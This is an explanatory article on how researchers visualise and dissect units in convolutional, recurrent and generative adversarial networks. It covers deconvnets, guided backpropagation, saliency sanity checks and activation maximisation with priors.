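# Visualising and dissecting deep networks: what pictures of units, labels and interventions show about convolutional, recurrent and generative adversarial models

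## The networks, their units, and four ways of examining them

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps until the function's outputs on a set of examples come close to the desired ones. Nobody decides what the intermediate quantities in the calculation should represent, so a network that works well can still be hard to understand. Feature visualisation, dissection and ablation are methods for studying those quantities in a trained network. Researchers have used them on convolutional networks that classify photographs, recurrent networks that process text, and generative adversarial networks that produce images. In each case they study units, the components that make up a layer. A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given input.

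### Convolutional classifiers

AlexNet is a convenient example because much of the early work examined it or close variants of it. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs to sort images into 1,000 classes. In that year's ImageNet competition, the averaged predictions of several such networks left the correct class out of the top five guesses for 15.3% of test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

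The input is a 224 by 224 pixel picture with three colour values at each pixel. The first layer has 96 filters, each a block of 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights. To apply a filter at one place, the network multiplies each weight by the colour value beneath it and adds up the products. It then moves the filter four pixels along and repeats the calculation until it has covered the picture. A rectified linear function, or ReLU, replaces every negative sum with zero. The result is a 55 by 55 grid of activations, called the filter's feature map, with high values where the picture resembles the filter.

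A unit of a convolutional layer is one channel, which consists of a filter and the map it produces. Some writers count every position on the map as a separate neuron. Krizhevsky and colleagues count 650,000 neurons this way in a network whose five convolutional layers have 1,376 units.

Max pooling follows some layers and shrinks each map. It keeps only the largest activation in each 3 × 3 neighbourhood, so a small shift of the pattern changes the result less. Each later convolutional layer applies its own filters to the stack of maps from the layer below. AlexNet ends in three fully connected layers, where each number depends on all the numbers in the layer below. A final step, the softmax, converts 1,000 scores into probabilities that add up to one.

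Depth also widens the part of the picture on which an activation depends, its receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the width for a network with a single path from input to output:

$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Here $k_l$ is the width of the filter or pooling window in layer $l$, and $s_i$ is the step by which layer $i$'s window moves. For AlexNet the formula gives 11 pixels in the first convolutional layer, then 51, 99, 131 and 163 in the next four. The last pooling step brings the width to 195. In ResNet-50, a deeper network from 2015, the width reaches 483 pixels, more than twice that of a 224-pixel picture. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that a pixel's influence falls off from the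 centre in a bell curve and that the effective field fills only a fraction of the theoretical one. Still, a high activation in a deep layer does not show which part of a large window excited the unit.

The simplest way to find a unit's function is to look at its weights, and this works in the first layer. An 11 × 11 × 3 filter has three numbers at each position, one each for red, green and blue, so a researcher can print it as a small colour picture. The picture is informative because, among patches of equal overall contrast, a patch that looks like the filter gives the largest weighted sum. Krizhevsky and colleagues printed all 96 filters and saw stripes at various angles and spacings, and blobs of colour.

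A second-layer filter in AlexNet measures 5 × 5 × 48. Its 48 slices apply to 48 feature maps from the layer below, which have no colour. One can still print the slices as grey squares, but a bright square means only, for example, "add a lot of unit 31 at this position", which helps only readers who know what unit 31 responds to. Krishna (2025), in a university lecture, calls the filters of higher layers "not that interesting" to look at. *Visualizing Weights*, an article from a project that tries to trace connections between units, describes the study of weights beyond the first layer as quite uncommon. Most researchers have examined activations instead.

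### Recurrent networks and the LSTM cell

A recurrent network takes in a sequence one item at a time and carries a set of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, worked with networks that receive text character by character and output a probability for every possible next character. In the plainest version the hidden state at step $t$ is

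$$h_t = \tanh\left(W\begin{pmatrix} x_t \\ h_{t-1} \end{pmatrix}\right)$$

where $x_t$ encodes the current character, $W$ is a table of weights that stays the same at every step, and tanh squeezes each result into the range from −1 to 1. In a network of several layers, each higher layer takes the hidden state of the layer below in place of $x_t$.

Such networks are hard to train over long stretches. Training sends a correction backwards through the steps, and repeated multiplication tends to shrink it to nothing or blow it up. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber designed the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, in 1997 to deal with the shrinking. It adds a second set of numbers, the memory cells $c_t$, and updates them as follows:

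$$c_t = f \odot c_{t-1} + i \odot g$$
$$h_t = o \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The sign ⊙ denotes elementwise multiplication, with each cell's values multiplied separately. At every step, the network computes $f$, $i$, $o$ and $g$ from the current input and the previous hidden state. The first three are gates with values between 0 and 1, and $g$ is a proposed change between −1 and 1.

- The forget gate $f$ sets how much of the old value stays. Despite its name, a value of 1 preserves the memory and 0 erases it.
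- The input gate $i$ sets how much of $g$ enters the cell.
- The output gate $o$ sets how much of the cell's content passes into the hidden state, and so to the rest of the network.

Because the update adds to the old value, a correction can travel back intact through many steps as long as the forget gate stays open.

For example, a cell can track whether the text is inside quotation marks. Its value starts at 0. At the opening mark, $i$ and $g$ are both 1, so the value becomes 1. For the characters that follow, $f$ is 1 and $i$ is 0, so the value persists. At the closing mark, $f$ drops to 0, and so does the value. Karpathy and colleagues say that choosing weights for such a cell by hand is simple. It was an open question whether training on real text would produce such weights, so they watched the cells to find out. A unit of a recurrent layer is one cell or one number of the hidden state.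 Its activations form a line along the text, whereas those of a convolutional unit form a grid across an image.

### Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of networks that train against each other. The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers, the latent vector $z$, into an image. The discriminator $D$ receives an image and outputs the probability that it came from the training photographs and not from the generator. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, who introduced the idea, compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police. They write the contest as

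$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is an average over real photographs $x$, and the second is an average over random latent vectors. In their experiments, Goodfellow and colleagues alternated between one small improvement to the discriminator and one to the generator. Early in training, the discriminator rejects the generator's crude images so confidently that the second term gives the generator almost nothing to learn from. Training the generator to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead avoids this problem. They also proved that, with unlimited capacity, the best solution is for the generator to reproduce the distribution of the training data exactly and for the discriminator to output one half for every image.

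The generator's objective contains no labels for objects, so if a unit turns out to match trees, no one supplied that category. In a generator, unlike in a classifier, the activations determine the picture, so a researcher can alter an activation and see how the picture changes. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) built their study, *GAN Dissection*, on this fact.

### Four kinds of evidence about a unit

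*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) shows a unit in the fourth layer of a classifier that responds strongly to dog faces. How can we tell that a unit does this?

The most direct way to examine a unit is to look at the inputs that activate it. The researcher runs a large set of photographs through the network and keeps those with the highest activations. Zeiler and Fergus kept nine for each unit, and their deconvnet also projected each activation back to the pixels that contributed to it. For a recurrent network, the equivalent is a passage of text with each character coloured by a cell's activation. These dataset examples are easy to interpret because they are real inputs, but the top-ranked photographs show only what activates a unit most strongly. A unit whose top nine images are all dog faces may also respond, slightly less strongly, to teapots.

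Photographs of dogs also contain things that accompany them, such as collars and lawns. Activation maximisation avoids this by synthesising an input for the unit. It starts with random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the unit's activation. Zeiler and Fergus credit the approach to Erhan and colleagues (2009), but object that the result depends on a careful choice of starting image and that the method does not show how far the pattern can vary while still exciting the unit.

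Dissection scores how well a unit matches a label, instead of relying on a human viewer's judgement. It enlarges the unit's feature map to the size of the image, keeps the region above a threshold, and compares that region with the one labelled as a given concept, such as "dog face". If the unit's region covers 300 pixels, the labelled region covers 400, and they share 200, the intersection over union is 200/500, or 0.4. The unit is given the label with the highest score. Because the score draws on many images, it can correct an impression formed from the top few. In Bau and colleagues' generator of living rooms, people called one unit "sofa" after viewing its 20 strongest examples, but its best match over 1,000 images was "ceiling". However, dissection can only assign labels it already has, and it had none for the white letterbox bars that another unit in the same network responded to.

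Unlike the methods above, intervention changes the network. Ablation forces the unit's activation to zero, insertion forces it to a high value, and the researcher records what happens to the output. In GAN dissection, the output is an image in which trees or doors may appear or disappear. For the dog-face unit, it is the probability of "dog", summed over the breeds because ImageNet labels dogs by breed.

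### What one can claim about a dog-face unit

"The unit accompanies dog faces" is a claim about correlation. It is true if the unit's activation is high where there are dog faces and low elsewhere, and dataset examples and label scores are the right evidence for it. Synthesised images add causal evidence about which pixels drive the unit, but they don't show how the unit affects the network's output.

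Dataset examples, synthesised images and label scores cannot establish how a unit affects the network's output. Two classifiers could have identical weights up to the fourth layer, but in one the later layers give the dog-face unit heavy weight, while in the other every connection leading out of it is zero. The unit would have the same examples, image and score in both classifiers, yet affect the output of only the first.

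Showing that a unit causes the output "dog" requires an intervention. The claim has good support if ablation lowers the probability of "dog" across many pictures of dogs and insertion raises it in pictures without them. A null result is harder to interpret. If ten units respond to dog faces, the other nine may make up for the loss of one, and the small drop would then understate that unit's role in the intact network. Insertion can force a unit to values that no photograph would produce, so its effect may have little to do with how the network ordinarily operates.

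Even a well-supported causal claim of this sort is about an average. "The unit explains why the network output 'dog' for this photograph" is about a single case, and it can be false even when the other two claims are true. For example, the dog may have its back to the camera, or its face may be visible but the body and the lead would have been enough without it. To support an explanation, a researcher has to show that the unit was active on this image, that its activation made a difference to this output, and how much of the output is left for other units to account for.

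Zeiler and Fergus approached this question by altering the picture instead of the unit. They slid a grey square over a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball and recorded the output for each position. When the square covered the face, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply and the network's top answer became "tennis ball". The most active fifth-layer unit, whose visualisation was a dog's face, lost much of its activation at the same positions. This is good evidence that the face mattered for this image, but weaker evidence about the unit, because the square disturbed every other unit whose receptive field it touched. In a photograph of a car from the same experiment, the most active unit responded to the lettering on the bodywork while the output depended most on the wheel, so it would have been wrong to explain the answer "car" by pointing to that unit.

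### Checks on the methods

A method can mislead even when its pictures look convincing, so researchers also test the methods themselves. Some of these tests are experiments, which may measure whether seeing a unit's pictures or label helps people understand the unit, or check whether the method finds a known answer, such as the function that a network was built to give one unit. Bau and colleagues ran a modest check with people. They collected 3,728 short descriptions of 512 units from online workers, and for 201 of the units at least half the workers used the same word. Dissection gave a confident label to 154 of those 201, and most raters judged 149 of the 154 labels accurate. This supports the labels, but only for units that people already found easy to name. The check did not test whether the units cause anything, so Bau and colleagues needed interventions for that.

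The other kind of check is proof, which means reasoning from the definition of a method to what it can or cannot establish for any network. The two classifiers with identical lower layers provide a simple proof that no picture computed from those layers alone can settle what a unit does to the output. Unlike an experiment, a proof covers every network that meets its assumptions, but real networks often don't meet them. Goodfellow and colleagues' theorem about the perfect generator, for example, assumes unlimited capacity, and they concede that its guarantee does not cover the networks people train in practice.

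## Projecting a unit's activity back onto real images

Dataset examples don't show which part of a photograph excited a unit. To narrow this down, Zeiler and Fergus used the deconvnet, which starts from one activation on one photograph and works backwards through the layers to produce a picture of the pixels that caused the activation. The pictures are sharp and persuasive, but later researchers found that much of their detail comes from the photograph and would appear whichever unit was chosen.

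### How the deconvnet works

The researcher first runs a photograph through the classifier and records the position of the largest activation in each max-pooling window. Zeiler and Fergus call these positions switches. The researcher then chooses one activation, sets all the others in its layer to zero, and carries the result back down through the layers by repeating three steps.

1. Unpooling puts each value back where the switch says the maximum was and fills the rest of the window with zeros. Suppose a 2 × 2 window held 1 and 7 in its top row and 3 and 2 in its bottom row. Pooling passed on the 7 and the switch recorded "top right", so a value of 4 on its way down goes to the top right.
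2. Rectification replaces negative values with zero. The reason given is that the classifier's own activations are never negative after a ReLU, so a valid reconstruction of them should not be either.
3. Filtering applies the transposed filters. On the way up, a filter multiplies a patch of values by its weights and adds the products into one number. The transposed filter spreads one number over a patch in proportion to the same weights. In practice this means flipping each filter vertically and horizontally.

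Layers without pooling skip the first step, and the cycle repeats until it reaches the pixels. The deconvnet needs no training because all its weights come from the classifier.

In this procedure, only the chosen activation and the switches depend on the photograph; the filters are the same for every image. If unpooling followed a fixed rule instead of the switches, two photographs that activated a unit equally at the same place would yield identical pictures. Zeiler and Fergus write that, because of the switches, a projection resembles a small piece of the original image, with its structures weighted by how much they contributed to the activation.

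A single projection shows one pattern that excites a unit, but not how far the pattern can vary. "Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" therefore shows the nine strongest activations of each feature map across the ImageNet validation images, each projected separately and printed beside the matching patch of photograph. Differences among the nine examples, such as the breed of a dog or the angle of its head, show what can change while the unit still responds strongly.

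### What Zeiler and Fergus found

The projections became more complex with depth. Second-layer units responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Third-layer units responded to textures, such as mesh, and to pieces of text. Fourth-layer units were more specific to particular classes. One responded to dog faces and another to birds' legs. Fifth-layer units responded to whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in varying poses.

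The nine patches for one fifth-layer unit seemed to have little in common, but the unit's projections showed the grass in the background and left out the objects in front. This is the clearest case of the deconvnet adding information to the dataset examples, because someone looking only at the patches could easily have missed the grass.

Zeiler and Fergus also projected the strongest activation of each of several randomly chosen units at eight stages of training, from the first epoch (one pass through the training images) to the 64th. The pictures for lower layers settled within a few epochs, but those for upper layers took shape only after 40 to 50. Some pictures changed abruptly because a different photograph had come to activate the unit most strongly.

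The most practical result was a change to the network's design. The first-layer filters in Krizhevsky and colleagues' network covered very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between. The second-layer projections contained aliasing, false patterns that appear when a grid samples an image too sparsely. Zeiler and Fergus blamed this on the first layer's four-pixel step. They shrank the first-layer filters from 11 × 11 to 7 × 7 and the step from four pixels to two, then trained the revised network from scratch. The error rates below are again for the top five guesses.

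| Network | Validation error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Krizhevsky and colleagues, one network | 18.2% | not given |
| Zeiler and Fergus's copy of it | 18.1% | not given |
| Revised design, one network | 16.5% | not given |
| Krizhevsky and colleagues, five networks | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| Revised design, five networks | 15.3% | 15.3% |

A combination of six networks, one of them with wider middle layers, reduced the test error to 14.8%. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from fixing the first layer, because Zeiler and Fergus give no result for a network with the first-layer changes alone. The revised network also had a two-pixel step in its second layer, and its third, fourth and fifth layers connected to every map in the layer below, whereas the original left out some connections to fit on two processors.

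They also retrained their copy of the original network with layers removed. Removing the third and fourth layers raised the validation error from 18.1% to 22.1%, and removing the first two fully connected layers raised it to 22.4%. Removing all four raised it to 50.1%, which led them to conclude that depth matters more than any one part. In another experiment, they kept the trained layers fixed and fitted a new classifier on top for Caltech-101, a smaller collection of object photographs. With 30 training images per class, a linear classifier reached 44.8% accuracy using first-layer activations, 72.3% using the third layer and 86.2% using the fifth. A network trained from scratch on Caltech-101 reached 46.5%.

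In the occlusion test, a grey square slides across a photograph. The third photograph, besides those of the Pomeranian and the car, contained several objects. The most active fifth-layer unit responded to people's faces, but the probability of the correct class fell most when the square covered the dog. So in two of the three examples, the most active unit was a poor guide to what the output depended on.

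A grey square can also add features to the image. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the colour of the square changes which regions seem important. Convolutional networks are very sensitive to edges, and a uniform square adds four of them. Other researchers had already replaced the uniform square with random pixel values, which makes the patch less likely to introduce a new feature.

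Another experiment tested whether the network treats the same part of an object alike in different photographs. Zeiler and Fergus took five pictures of dogs facing the camera and masked, for example, the left eye in each. Let $x_i^l$ be the activations of layer $l$ for picture $i$, and $\tilde{x}_i^l$ the activations after masking. The change is $\epsilon_i^l = x_i^l - \tilde{x}_i^l$, and the score compares its signs across all pairs of pictures:

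$$\Delta_l = \sum_{i \neq j} \mathcal{H}\left(\mathrm{sign}(\epsilon_i^l), \mathrm{sign}(\epsilon_j^l)\right)$$

The Hamming distance $\mathcal{H}$ counts the places where two lists differ, so the score is low if hiding the left eye raises and lowers the same activations for every dog image. The published scores are averages.

| Masked part | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
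| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random part | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

In the fifth layer, masking an eye has a more consistent effect than masking a random part of the dog. The evidence for the nose is weaker because its range overlaps with that of the random parts. By the seventh layer the difference has almost disappeared, which Zeiler and Fergus suggest may be because the upper layers are separating the breeds. Five photographs of dogs are too few to support a general conclusion about object parts.

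### Three ways back through a ReLU

The deconvnet resembles backpropagation, which is also used in training. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used backpropagation to make a saliency map, which shows the gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels, that is, how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Backpropagation finds this gradient by passing a signal down through the layers. It treats filters and pooling just as the deconvnet does and differs only at the ReLU.

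Plain backpropagation blocks the returning signal wherever the forward input to the ReLU was negative, because a small change there would have had no effect on the output. The deconvnet ignores the forward input and blocks any returning value that is itself negative. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, combined the two rules in guided backpropagation, which lets a value through only if both it and the forward input are positive. Here is what each rule does to the same four values:

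| | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward input | 2 | −1 | 3 | −4 |
| Returning signal | −1 | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| Plain backpropagation | −1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Deconvnet | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

At the first place, the −1 means that a higher activation there would have lowered the activation under study. Plain backpropagation keeps this negative evidence, while the other two rules discard it. At the second place, the ReLU was off, yet the deconvnet passes the 2 through as if it had been on. Only plain backpropagation gives a true gradient, but its maps are the noisiest, which helps explain why people preferred the alternatives.

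Springenberg and colleagues needed a new rule because their network had no max pooling, and so no switches. Without switches, the deconvnet produced clear patterns for units in the first three layers but no recognisable structure higher up. They reasoned that a unit in a low layer responds to roughly one pattern, which the weights alone can reproduce, while one in a high layer responds to many patterns, so no single picture can represent them all. They then replaced the longer steps in the trained network with 2 × 2 max pooling to obtain switches. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without switches, but the deconvnet failed completely without them in the highest layers. Its reliance on switches made it hard to tell whether its pictures show what the unit has learned or what was in the photograph.

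### How much of the picture comes from the photograph

One can test whether the picture depicts the unit by holding the photograph fixed and changing the unit. In *Salient deconvolutional networks*, Mahendran and Vedaldi ran a photograph through AlexNet and kept the switches and the masks that record which ReLUs were on. They then started the backward pass from the most active unit, another unit chosen at random, and a random positive mixture of all the units. The three pictures should have looked different if they depicted the units, but they barely differed, especially when the backward pass started from the output layer. The same was true of guided backpropagation and, in this comparison, of plain backpropagation.

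In a separate experiment, Mahendran and Vedaldi trained networks to reconstruct the photograph from AlexNet's output with the help of the switches, the ReLU masks or both. The reconstruction error was 36% lower with the switches than with the masks, and using both reduced it by a further 15%. The switches therefore contain a great deal of information about the photograph. These figures don't measure how much of a deconvnet picture comes from the switches, because the deconvnet, unlike these networks, is not trained to reconstruct photographs.

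The switches alone don't account for the crisp outlines. When Mahendran and Vedaldi compared eight versions of the backward pass, object edges appeared only in those that rectified the returning signal. With the guided rule, the object remained recognisable even after they discarded the switches and put every value in the centre of its window. They also tested whether the pictures could help separate an object from its background. A standard segmentation program achieved an average intersection over union of 48.3% when it started from the deconvnet's pictures of AlexNet's most active output unit. It achieved 46.3% with a fixed blob instead and 57.1% with plain saliency maps. However, they could not obtain Zeiler and Fergus's own network, and their deconvnet pictures were less sharp than the published ones.

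Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, showed mathematically how a backward pass can copy the photograph. Their argument begins with a small network whose weights are random, so that it has learned nothing. Take a patch $y$ of the image and a filter $w$ whose weights come from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation $c$. The average over all such filters is zero. Now count only the filters that are active on the patch, which are those with a positive weighted sum:

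$$\mathbb{E}\left[w \cdot \mathbb{1}(w^{T}y > 0)\right] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}$$

The term $\mathbb{1}(w^{T}y > 0)$ is 1 for an active filter and 0 otherwise. The right-hand side is a faint copy of the patch because the component of $w$ along $y$ is positive in every active filter, while the components perpendicular to $y$ are as often positive as negative and cancel out.

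Guided backpropagation computes an average of this kind. The forward mask selects the active filters, and rectifying the backward signal keeps them from cancelling. With enough filters, the recovered patches fit together into an approximate copy of the photograph, whichever class score the backward pass started from. Plain backpropagation selects the same filters but multiplies some by positive and others by negative numbers, so the sum is noise. The deconvnet uses only positive multipliers but also produces noise, because it does not select the active filters. In networks with max pooling, the switches make roughly this selection, because the largest value in a window usually comes from an active filter.

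The experiments matched the theory. In a random three-layer network with 256 filters, guided backpropagation reproduced a photograph of a tabby cat, but the deconvnet produced noise. After Nie and colleagues added a max-pooling layer, the deconvnet showed the cat too. In VGG-16, a much deeper classifier, both methods reproduced the cat in fine detail when all the weights were random.

A trained network copies the photograph only partially, because its learned filters respond to some patches, such as those with edges, and not to others. This filtering depends on training but has little to do with the class. Nie and colleagues made a tiny change to a photograph of a panda so that the trained VGG-16 output "busby" instead. The plain saliency map changed considerably, but the deconvnet and guided backpropagation pictures stayed almost the same.

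Most of these tests start from the class scores, whereas Zeiler and Fergus started from convolutional units, so the result applies most directly to their pictures of units in the deepest layers. For the second and third layers, the patterns that Springenberg and colleagues obtained without switches are reassuring, because they could not have come from a photograph.

### Randomising the weights

A picture that explains a trained network should change if one destroys what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into two tests. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random values, starting at the output and moving down one block at a time, and compared each new saliency map with the original. In the second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than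 95% of them. Such a network can do no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which weights the last layer's feature maps by their gradients, passed both tests, but guided backpropagation failed. Its map for an image of a junco, a small bird, hardly changed even when every weight in Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, was random. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, which uses no network, produces very similar pictures. A viewer can easily mistake the bird's outline for the reason the network output "junco".

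They did not test the deconvnet itself. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, included it in a larger comparison on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network, and found that its pictures, too, do not depend on the weights of the later layers. The same was true of most other methods that replace the gradient with a modified rule. Several of these rules in effect multiply the returning signal by a matrix of non-negative numbers at each layer. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the product of many such matrices approaches one that turns every starting signal into the same pattern, varying only in strength. The deconvnet and guided backpropagation lose the information differently, through the extra ReLU that Nie and colleagues had analysed. DeepLIFT was the only modified method whose pictures did depend on the later layers, because its rule lets positive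 and negative contributions affect each other as the signal travels back.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the choice of test images. Most ImageNet photographs have a single object in the middle, and so do the pictures of handwritten digits that Adebayo and colleagues also used. A good map of a trained network would highlight that object, but a map of a random network might highlight it too, because nothing else is there. The maps would then be similar because of the images rather than a fault in the method. To separate these explanations, Yona and Greenfeld combined two photographs in each image, for instance an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object that belonged to a chosen group of classes. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for a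 random one.

This shows that training affects the output of guided backpropagation. It does not overturn the finding about later layers, because Yona and Greenfeld compared whole networks, including the convolutional layers that filter the image. They did not test the deconvnet, and they do not recommend guided backpropagation on this evidence. They conclude that passing the test means little, since guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both pass on the new images.

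Later work mostly agrees with the original conclusion. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that all the tested methods that leave the gradient unmodified respond to randomised weights. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) presents both randomisation tests as standard and repeats the criticism of guided backpropagation.

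### Which of the 2013 findings stand

Much of what Zeiler and Fergus found did not depend on the deconvnet. They established the lower error rates, the importance of depth and the usefulness of each layer for Caltech-101 by training networks and measuring their accuracy. The gaps in the first-layer filters were visible in the weights. The occlusion and dog-face tests compare activations and outputs directly, so their limits come from the colour of the occluding square and the small number of photographs.

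The account of what each layer responds to rests partly on the image patches printed beside the projections. Nine patches of dog faces would suggest that a unit responds to dog faces even without a deconvnet, at least as a description of its strongest examples. The Caltech-101 results are consistent with this account, but they measure the usefulness of a whole layer, not what individual units respond to.

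Zeiler and Fergus thought that the occlusion test also validated the projections, because a unit's activation fell when the grey square covered the region shown in its picture. This is good evidence that the projection shows the right location. But a plain crop of the photograph would have passed too, so the test does not show that the deconvnet picked out the right details within the region.

The claim that this unit responds to grass is therefore less certain than it looked. The patches had little else in common, and the claim relies on what the projections kept and left out. One could test it by covering the grass with random pixels, then the objects in front, and seeing which lowers the activation more. Zeiler and Fergus report no such test for this unit. The figure of 40 to 50 epochs is similarly weak because it comes from judging projections by eye, and even an untrained network with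 random weights can produce a detailed projection.

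## Synthesising the image that excites a unit most

Activation maximisation starts its search from random noise, so it does not need a photograph as the deconvnet does. Unless the search is restricted, the resulting image looks like noise. Most research on the method since 2009 has therefore been about these restrictions, or priors, which also determine part of what appears in the image.

### The objective and the loop

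Let $f(x)$ be the unit's activation for image $x$. The method looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; f(x) - \lambda R(x)$$

The penalty $R(x)$ is large for images that look unnatural, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. For a deep network no formula gives $x^*$ directly, so a program approaches it in small steps:

1. Fill an image with random pixel values.
2. Run the image through the network and calculate $f(x) - \lambda R(x)$.
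3. Use backpropagation to find the gradient of this quantity with respect to the pixels.
4. Move every pixel a little in the direction that raises it: $x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \nabla_x \left(f(x) - \lambda R(x)\right)$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) point out in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* that this procedure is almost the same as training a network, except that the weights stay fixed and the input changes. They run it for 1,000 steps. The search finds only a local maximum, so the picture depends on the starting image.

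The same loop works for a unit at one position, a unit's whole feature map, a layer or an output class. For class $i$, researchers usually maximise the score $z_i$ before the softmax instead of the probability after it. The probability, $e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, also rises when the other scores fall, so optimising it can make "bee" more probable without making the image look more like a bee. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) got better pictures from the scores, but they suggest in *Feature Visualization* that the reason may simply be that the softmax is harder to optimise through.

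### Why the search produces noise

A 224 by 224 colour image contains 150,528 values. Suppose each runs from 0 to 1, and changing any one of them changes the unit's activation by only 0.01 times as much. Shifting every value by 0.01 in whichever direction increases the activation then raises it by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15, even though each pixel has little effect and the shift is too faint to notice. The direction varies from one pixel to the next, so the added pattern looks like noise, and the search keeps strengthening it.

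The network's design makes this noise worse. When a filter or pooling window moves several pixels at a time, some pixels fall inside more windows than others, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. Olah and colleagues think this is an important cause of the noise but say they don't fully understand it.

The unit really does respond to the noise, so the noise is not simply a failure of the search. Nie and colleagues exploited the same sensitivity with their slightly altered photograph of a panda. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, note that such patterns appear less often in networks that resist these alterations, which suggests that the patterns reflect the network as well as the search. Suppressing the noise limits the study to how the unit responds to images that resemble photographs.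 This is sensible for a network that classifies photographs, but it makes the result depend on the prior as well as the unit.

### A prior at work on two pixels

Suppose an image has two pixels and a unit computes $3x_1 + x_2$. Without a penalty, the activation increases without limit as the pixels get brighter. Subtracting the penalty $\tfrac{1}{2}(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$ gives an objective whose derivatives, $3 - x_1$ and $1 - x_2$, are both zero at (3, 1), so that is the best image. It is a faithful picture of the unit because its pixels are in the same proportion as the unit's weights.

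Photographs are mostly smooth, so a researcher might add a second penalty, $(x_1 - x_2)^2$, for differences between neighbouring pixels. The conditions become

$$3 - x_1 - 2(x_1 - x_2) = 0, \qquad 1 - x_2 + 2(x_1 - x_2) = 0$$

and the best image moves to (2.2, 1.8). The difference between the pixels falls from 2 to 0.4, so 80% of the contrast has gone, although the unit is unchanged. Someone who saw only this picture would conclude that the unit responds to nearly uniform brightness. The activation gives little warning, since it falls only from 10 to 8.4.

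### Penalties, jitter and blurring

Erhan and colleagues introduced activation maximisation in 2009 and used very little regularisation. In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues applied it to the class scores of a convolutional network and penalised the sum of the squared pixel values, the first penalty in the two-pixel example. This penalty keeps pixel values from growing without limit, but it doesn't specifically discourage noise, because a checkerboard and a smooth blob with the same sum of squares receive the same penalty.

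Mahendran and Vedaldi worked on the related problem of finding an image that reproduces a given set of activations. Grün and colleagues report that Mahendran and Vedaldi got clearer images by raising the pixel values to a power higher than two, and more natural ones by adding total variation, a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels. The second penalty in the two-pixel example is of this kind.

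DeepDream, which Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka released in 2015, maximises the sum of the squared activations of an entire layer. Squaring gives the strongest activations the most weight, so whatever already excites the layer becomes more prominent. DeepDream also introduced jitter, which shifts the image by a few random pixels before each step. Moving a fine stripe pattern such as +1, −1, +1, −1 by one pixel reverses its signs, so the contributions from different shifts cancel, while a broad pattern barely changes and keeps getting stronger. The method works at several scales, from a small version of the image to a large one.

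In the same year, Nguyen, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues blurred the image at every step. Suppose each step adds 1 to the strength of both a broad wave and a fine one, and the blur then keeps 99% of the broad wave and 50% of the fine one. The broad wave settles at a strength of 99 and the fine wave at 1. Olah and colleagues show that blurring is equivalent to a penalty that is larger for finer patterns, which have higher frequencies.

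Blurring an image and penalising its total variation both weaken real edges along with noise. In 2016, Tyka used a bilateral filter, which smooths an image but preserves its edges. Øygard had blurred the gradient instead of the image, so fine detail could still build up if it appeared consistently in the gradient.

### Learned image generators

All these priors use simple rules about pixels. In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues replaced the rules with a second network that had learned to produce realistic images. The search then changes the generator's latent vector $z$, not the pixels:

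$$z^* = \arg\max_z f(G(z)), \qquad x^* = G(z^*)$$

Every candidate is now an image that the generator can produce, which rules out most noise. A related method by the same group uses a denoising autoencoder, a network that restores damaged images, to estimate which small changes would make a picture more probable. The method combines this estimate with the probability of a class to generate varied, realistic images of that class.

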